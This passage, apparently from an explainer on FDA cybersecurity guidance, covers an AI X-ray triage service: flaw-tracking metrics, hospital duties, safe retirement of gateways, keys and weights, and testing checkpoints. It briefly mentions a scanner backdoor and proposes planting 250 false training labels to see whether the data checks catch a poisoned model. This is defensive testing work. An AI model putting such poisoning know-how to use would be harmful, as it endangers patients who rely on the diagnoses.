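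A manufacturer can get good scores by not looking for flaws. If it finds two and fixes both, it scores 100%, however many it missed. The second measure also leaves out the time before discovery. If the scanner backdoor went unnoticed for 100 days and the manufacturer replaced the model one day after finding it, the recorded time would be one day. FDA accepts additional measures, so the manufacturer should also report the time from a flaw's release to its discovery, and how much testing it did.

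### What hospitals have to do

FDA calls device security a responsibility shared among manufacturers, healthcare facilities, healthcare providers and patients. In the example, hospitals control their own networks, staff accounts and scanners. They also have to install gateway updates, return confirmed diagnoses and tell the manufacturer when a scanner's software changes. Without that notice, the manufacturer could spend days investigating a harmless update as an attack.

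The manufacturer has to make these tasks possible. FDA suggests that product instructions explain which network ports the product uses, how to configure it securely, where to find its logs and how to get authorised updates. The manufacturer should also give hospitals a machine-readable SBOM so they can check whether a newly announced flaw affects them.

FDA says a manufacturer should transfer a risk to users only after assessing it and explaining it to them, and should consider testing whether they can carry out the instructions. If radiologists in a usability test mistake "not analysed" for a negative result, the manufacturer should redesign the display, since a warning in the manual would probably not help them on a busy night. A small hospital may have nobody who can review security logs, so the contract should specify who will.

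### Ending support and retiring the product

Support can end long before hospitals stop using a product. FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users when support will end, if they know or expect the date. If devices stay in service after that, the manufacturer should already have agreed and communicated a process for transferring the risks, and should warn users that those risks will probably grow.

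The manufacturer can shut down the X-ray service's cloud model on its own, but the gateway programs will still be on 40 hospital networks. It should retire the parts in an order that keeps them under its control.

1. **Disconnect the gateways.** Send a final signed update that stops each gateway from sending images, and confirm with all 40 hospitals that it worked. Keep the service's internet address registered, so that nobody else can buy it and receive traffic from a forgotten gateway.
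2. **Withdraw the keys.** Cancel the gateways' credentials, then destroy the key that signs updates. Destroying it earlier would prevent the final update, and leaving it in existence would let a thief sign a malicious one.
3. **Remove deployed models.** Delete weights from live servers, fallback systems, test computers and backups. Ask contractors and partners to do the same.
4. **Delete patient data.** Include images, labels, logs and copies held by suppliers. For encrypted backups, destroying every copy of the decryption key makes the data unreadable.

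The manufacturer can't delete everything immediately, because FDA's quality rules require it to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. Investigators might also need the old weights if a patient turns out to have been harmed. The manufacturer could keep one encrypted copy of the weights offline, with a named owner and a deletion date, and store the key separately. Because the weights may reveal facts about patients, this copy needs the same protection as patient data.

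### When checkpoints become paperwork

Nine checkpoints could produce many signatures without making a product much more secure. Staff may learn which answers get a product approved, and an owner whose bonus depends on the launch date may never refuse approval. A slow approval process can also leave a dangerous flaw unfixed. FDA bases its recommended documentation on its experience evaluating vulnerable devices, which is useful evidence but does not show that manufacturers with more checkpoints harm fewer patients.

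The objection is a good reason to test the checkpoints themselves. Once a year, a separate team could add 250 false labels to a copy of the training data and see whether the data check or the scanner test stops the resulting model. If neither does, the manufacturer should change the checks, however complete the paperwork is. It should also redesign or drop any checkpoint that has never stopped anything, including a planted fault. For critical fixes, it needs an emergency procedure with a short list of essential tests before release and the rest soon afterwards.

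A small manufacturer could combine the nine decisions into one meeting before training, one before release and a monthly meeting afterwards. The same person could own several decisions, but someone outside the development team should be able to stop a release. A small company selling a cyber device must still meet the requirements of section 524B.

It should first secure accounts, backups and signing keys against the conventional attacks that hospitals already suffer. It should also list its software components, model versions and label suppliers, and publish a contact address for vulnerability reports. Before the first hospital goes live, it needs a trusted test set for each scanner, an agreement that hospitals will return their positive reports and a tested way to turn triage off. It can postpone automatic updates, and even the first retraining if monitoring shows that the model still works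 on current images. Keeping the model locked for another year would stop newly poisoned data from affecting patients.
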